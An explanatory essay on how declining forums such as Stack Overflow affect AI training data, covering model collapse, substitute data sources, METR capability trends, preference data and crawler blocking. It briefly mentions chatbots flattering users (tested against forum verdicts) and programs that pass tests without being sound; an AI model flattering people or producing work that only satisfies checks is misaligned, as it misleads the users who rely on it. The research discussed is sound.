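*The Curse of Recursion* (2023), by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, describes "model collapse", which occurs when developers train each new model on the output of the last. Rare material disappears first, and later models produce a narrower and less accurate imitation of the original text.

For example, suppose 100 forum answers discuss an error message. Ninety-nine recommend reinstalling the program, and one explains a rare fault in a graphics driver. A model learns these proportions perfectly and generates 100 new answers. The chance that none of them mentions the driver is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If the developer trains the next model only on the new answers, its training data may not include the explanation. After five rounds of training each model only on the previous model's answers, the chance that the explanation has disappeared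 is over 70%. If the developer keeps the original 100 answers and adds the new ones, the explanation stays in the training data for every later model.

Ordinary errors accumulate in a similar way. Imagine that each model estimates an average from a batch of data, then generates an equally large batch for its successor. Call the first model's expected squared error 1. Each new batch adds its own random error:

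`newest batch only: error after G generations = G`

`all batches kept: error after G generations = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²`

In the second case, the newest batch makes up only 1/G of the data, so its random error has much less effect. The sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64.

| Generation | Error, newest batch only | Error, all batches kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.36 |
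| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this limit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise found that errors level off when developers add synthetic data to human data instead of replacing the human data.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, arguing that the damage generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks almost to nothing. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. One of the paper's comparisons held the total at 500 examples, so each synthetic example replaced a real one, which is a good way to test whether synthetic data is as useful as human data. The studies of accumulating data tested whether errors grow without limit, and *Position* (2025) points out that they need not, even as the human share of the data falls towards zero.

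An active forum would help further, because it supplies new human writing for every round of training. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that such training stays stable if the new human data gets enough weight. A shrinking forum could therefore still be useful to a developer who gave its few new posts extra weight.

But these analyses generally assume that the facts stay the same. Keeping the old Stack Overflow archive protects Ana's 2019 answer from being forgotten, but the archive has no information about a fault that appeared in 2026. In programming, models are more likely to lack information about new software than to collapse.

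### Can other data replace forum posts?

The best substitutes bring in information from outside the model, whoever or whatever writes the text.

**Documentation and code** are the most obvious alternative to forum writing. Kandpal and colleagues used openly licensed programs, design documents for the Python language, and GitHub discussions where people report bugs. *Olmo 3* credits its gains in science, mathematics and code largely to a greater emphasis on technical data. But documentation mainly describes how software should work, while forum questions show where it fails or confuses people. GitHub discussions cover some of those failures, especially for open-source software.

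**Rewritten human text** provides more training data from a limited archive. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a generator that rephrases and reformats existing documents. In tests with models of 400 million parameters, leaving out the new formats lowered scores for world knowledge by 4.6%. Rewriting can help a model learn more from Ana's answer, but it cannot supply an answer she never wrote. Any facts the generator adds come from its earlier training.

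Training on **tasks with checkable answers** produces new information. A model writes a program, a computer runs tests on it, and training rewards the attempts that pass, so the model can discover a solution that no person has posted. The method works less well when a program passes its tests but is hard to maintain, and it helps little with questions on Stack Exchange's parenting site, where no test can settle the answer.

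Paid experts can write answers where a developer knows its model is weak. Forum users also raise problems the developer has not thought of, because anyone who runs into one can post. A developer can afford to commission selected examples, but not to replace a whole archive. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote pretraining text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

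**Users' private chats** are probably the closest substitute for new forum questions. People bring chatbots their code and error messages, and a reply such as "that didn't work" is a kind of downvote. But someone who solves the problem has little reason to return and explain how, and no other expert is there to correct a bad solution. Private chats also raise the question of consent again. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that a chat may include pages the chatbot looked up. A developer who trains on chats could therefore take in text from a site that allowed look-ups but refused training.

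Stack Overflow for Agents, the company's test service where AI agents share solutions, could preserve some of what those chats lose. An agent that runs a fix and records the result learns from the software itself. If other agents approve the fix only because it sounds right, they may repeat the same mistake. Its posts will be much more valuable as training data if they record which software version an agent used, what it ran and what happened.

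### Why did models improve while questions collapsed?

The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported up to 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Over the same period, Stack Overflow lost nearly all of the new questions it was still getting.

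This is strong evidence that models did not need a steady supply of new Stack Overflow questions to get better at programming. Predictions that they would soon stop improving without those questions were wrong.

Forum writing may still have mattered, even though models kept improving at programming as Stack Overflow declined. AI developers still had the old archive, from which models could learn the basics of most programming languages, along with more computing power, better training methods and the other sources described above. Nobody has trained an otherwise identical model with data from a Stack Overflow that stayed active to see whether it would have improved faster.

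The 27-hour figure is also limited to tasks with checkable answers, for which developers can most easily create training data. METR found that models also improved on tasks that are hard to score. But these results are weak evidence that a model could diagnose an obscure fault in one company's accounting software, and weaker still for subjects such as gardening or tenancy law, where a model cannot run an experiment to check its advice.

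### Whose judgement shapes the model?

Forums provide votes as well as facts, and developers have used those votes as preference data. When developers replace the votes with ratings from hired workers or other models, forum users no longer determine which answers are treated as good.

Forum voters are self-selected, so they don't represent the general public and aren't reliable judges of fact. A developer who hires raters can recruit from more countries and pay doctors or programmers to check facts, which could make the preferences more representative and more accurate. But the developer also chooses the raters and writes their instructions, and can tell them to prefer whatever suits the product.

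A developer can also write down principles and have a model apply them, a method Anthropic described in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The model compares two replies using a principle, such as choosing the less harmful one, and its choices become preference data. Written principles are easier to debate than millions of votes. But a phrase such as "less harmful" leaves a lot to the judgement the model acquired in training. If that training included forum votes, Ana's voters may still have some influence after the developer stops collecting votes.

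Outsiders can inspect some of these methods much more easily than others. The Stanford researchers could identify the effects of early posting and herding without an AI developer's permission because Reddit's posts, times and scores were public. To inspect the work of hired raters, an outsider would need their instructions, their comparisons and some information about who they were, and companies rarely publish all of this in full. When a model does the judging, a company can publish its principles and still keep the model's individual judgements private.

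Public forums also provide verdicts, such as those on "Am I the Asshole", that researchers can use as a baseline when testing chatbots for flattery. If a developer's own model wrote the verdicts, the test would mainly measure whether a chatbot agreed with that model.

Restrictions can also change a model's behaviour by changing which sources remain. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of news outlets with a high rating for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 4% of those with a low rating. In FineWeb, a large collection of web text, the share from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between the 2020 and 2025 releases. Blocking cannot explain all of that fall, since sites could not block OpenAI's crawler by name until 2023. However, the share of FineWeb text that a classifier rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

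The same thing could happen with forums. If carefully moderated forums refuse training and carelessly moderated ones do not, a developer that respects those refusals will train its models more on text from the careless ones. Nobody seems to have compared how often the two kinds of forum opt out.

### Does paid access favour the largest developers?

Google can afford a contract with Reddit, but a university laboratory or a small company usually cannot. Some news publishers already treat developers differently depending on whether they have a contract. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of its rivals.

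Blocking can also hurt people and organisations it isn't aimed at. AnswerIndex found that 17.8% of sites block Common Crawl, a web archive, slightly more than the share that block OpenAI. Longpre and colleagues report that more than 10,000 research articles cite the archive. Website owners block it because AI developers use its copies. A large developer can instead send its own crawler or buy a licence, but a student often has no other source. Mozilla Foundation's *AI training can undermine the open web* makes the same complaint on behalf of archivists, independent developers and public-interest researchers.

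Some evidence points the other way. In April 2024, robots.txt files shut OpenAI out of 25.9% of the text from C4's largest sites, but Cohere out of only 4.9% and Meta out of 4.1%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that website owners often did not know the names of the less prominent crawlers. Small developers can also use old collections such as Dolma, and the Comma models show that they can build a respectable model from openly licensed text. Stack Exchange's licence especially helps them because it gives everyone the same permission.

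Paid access to Reddit is therefore unlikely to decide which companies can build a capable model. It matters more for products that need recent posts, such as a search engine that answers questions about a new phone. A small company may be able to train on Reddit posts from 2022, but those posts can't show whether this month's update drains the phone's battery.

Private chats may give the largest developers a more lasting advantage. A company with hundreds of millions of users sees new questions and failed answers every day without paying a forum for them. A new competitor could once download many of the same questions from Stack Overflow, but now it has to attract its own users before it can learn what they ask.
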